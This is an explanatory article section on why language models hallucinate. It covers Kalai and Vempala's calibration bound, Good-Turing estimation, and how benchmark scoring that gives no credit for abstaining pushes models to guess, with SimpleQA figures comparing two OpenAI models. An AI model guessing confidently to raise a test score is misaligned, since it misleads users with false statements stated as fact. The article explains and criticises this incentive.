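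The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination when the correct answer is "yes", because the two answers differ. In the ordinary sense of the word, "I don't know" isn't a hallucination, because it isn't a false statement about the subject. A program that answers ten questions from a checked list and responds "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates in that sense, although it isn't very useful. Xu and colleagues prove only that a model will inevitably fail to give the right answer sometimes.

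### Facts that appear once in training

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a bound on how often some models will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. A model cannot determine whether this is true if its training data doesn't include it.

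The bound uses an estimation method that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 are the only ones of their species in the record, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if half of the lunch reports in the training data contain a fact that appears only once, about half of future reports will contain a new fact.

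Kalai and Vempala assume that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text. A calibrated model must therefore produce new lunch statements about half the time. It can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more of them are false, because Alexa Wilkins had only one of the many lunches she might have had. So nearly all of the model's new statements will be false.

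Let M be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number n of training documents. For at least 99 per cent of possible training sets, the simplest version of the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Even with error-free training data, the hallucination rate is at least 49 per cent when there are a million documents, M = 0.5, the model is perfectly calibrated, and there are a million possible falsehoods for each true fact. The bound assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that on average all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the result also works as an estimate, with a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equal to the share of facts missing from its training data.

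The bound is close to zero for facts that appear many times. The title of a published article usually appears in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They also see none for it to make errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. Both kinds of error must have other causes, such as a model too small to store everything it has read.

They warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because a model doesn't have to be calibrated. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would state no falsehoods in their setting. It would predict real text poorly, since half of the lunch facts there are new, but chatbot users don't need it to predict what strangers had for lunch. A model that admits ignorance more often than ordinary writers do is also harmlessly miscalibrated. Developers already give up some calibration to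 reduce falsehoods when they train a model further after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI reported that this further training reduced GPT-4's hallucinations but worsened its calibration on a multiple-choice test.

### Tests that reward guessing

Even if models can abstain, they often guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false statements first arise because a model cannot always distinguish them from facts, and persist because most tests reward guessing.

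Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others. Guessing raises its score from 60 to 70 on average, but it also produces an average of 30 false statements that the model would avoid by abstaining. If the test took off a point for each wrong answer, the model would average 40 by guessing and still score 60 by abstaining.

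A model should be more confident before answering when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)c, which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the existing tests that dominate public rankings. They think adding more hallucination tests would not be enough, since developers would still train their models to do well on the existing ones. Human raters can create the same incentive during training, because they often prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one.

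Figures that OpenAI published in September 2025 show how much the scoring matters. They come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first if only right answers count, although it made nearly three times as many false statements as the other model. OpenAI has since released newer models, and error rates on hard questions don't predict those in ordinary use. But the comparison shows that a model can avoid most of its false statements while giving only slightly fewer right answers.

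Training can directly encourage models to abstain when they don't know the answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" as well as for answering correctly. A moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward controlled how cautious the models became.

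To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some sign of which answers are doubtful. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's probabilities or internal values, or by asking it further questions.
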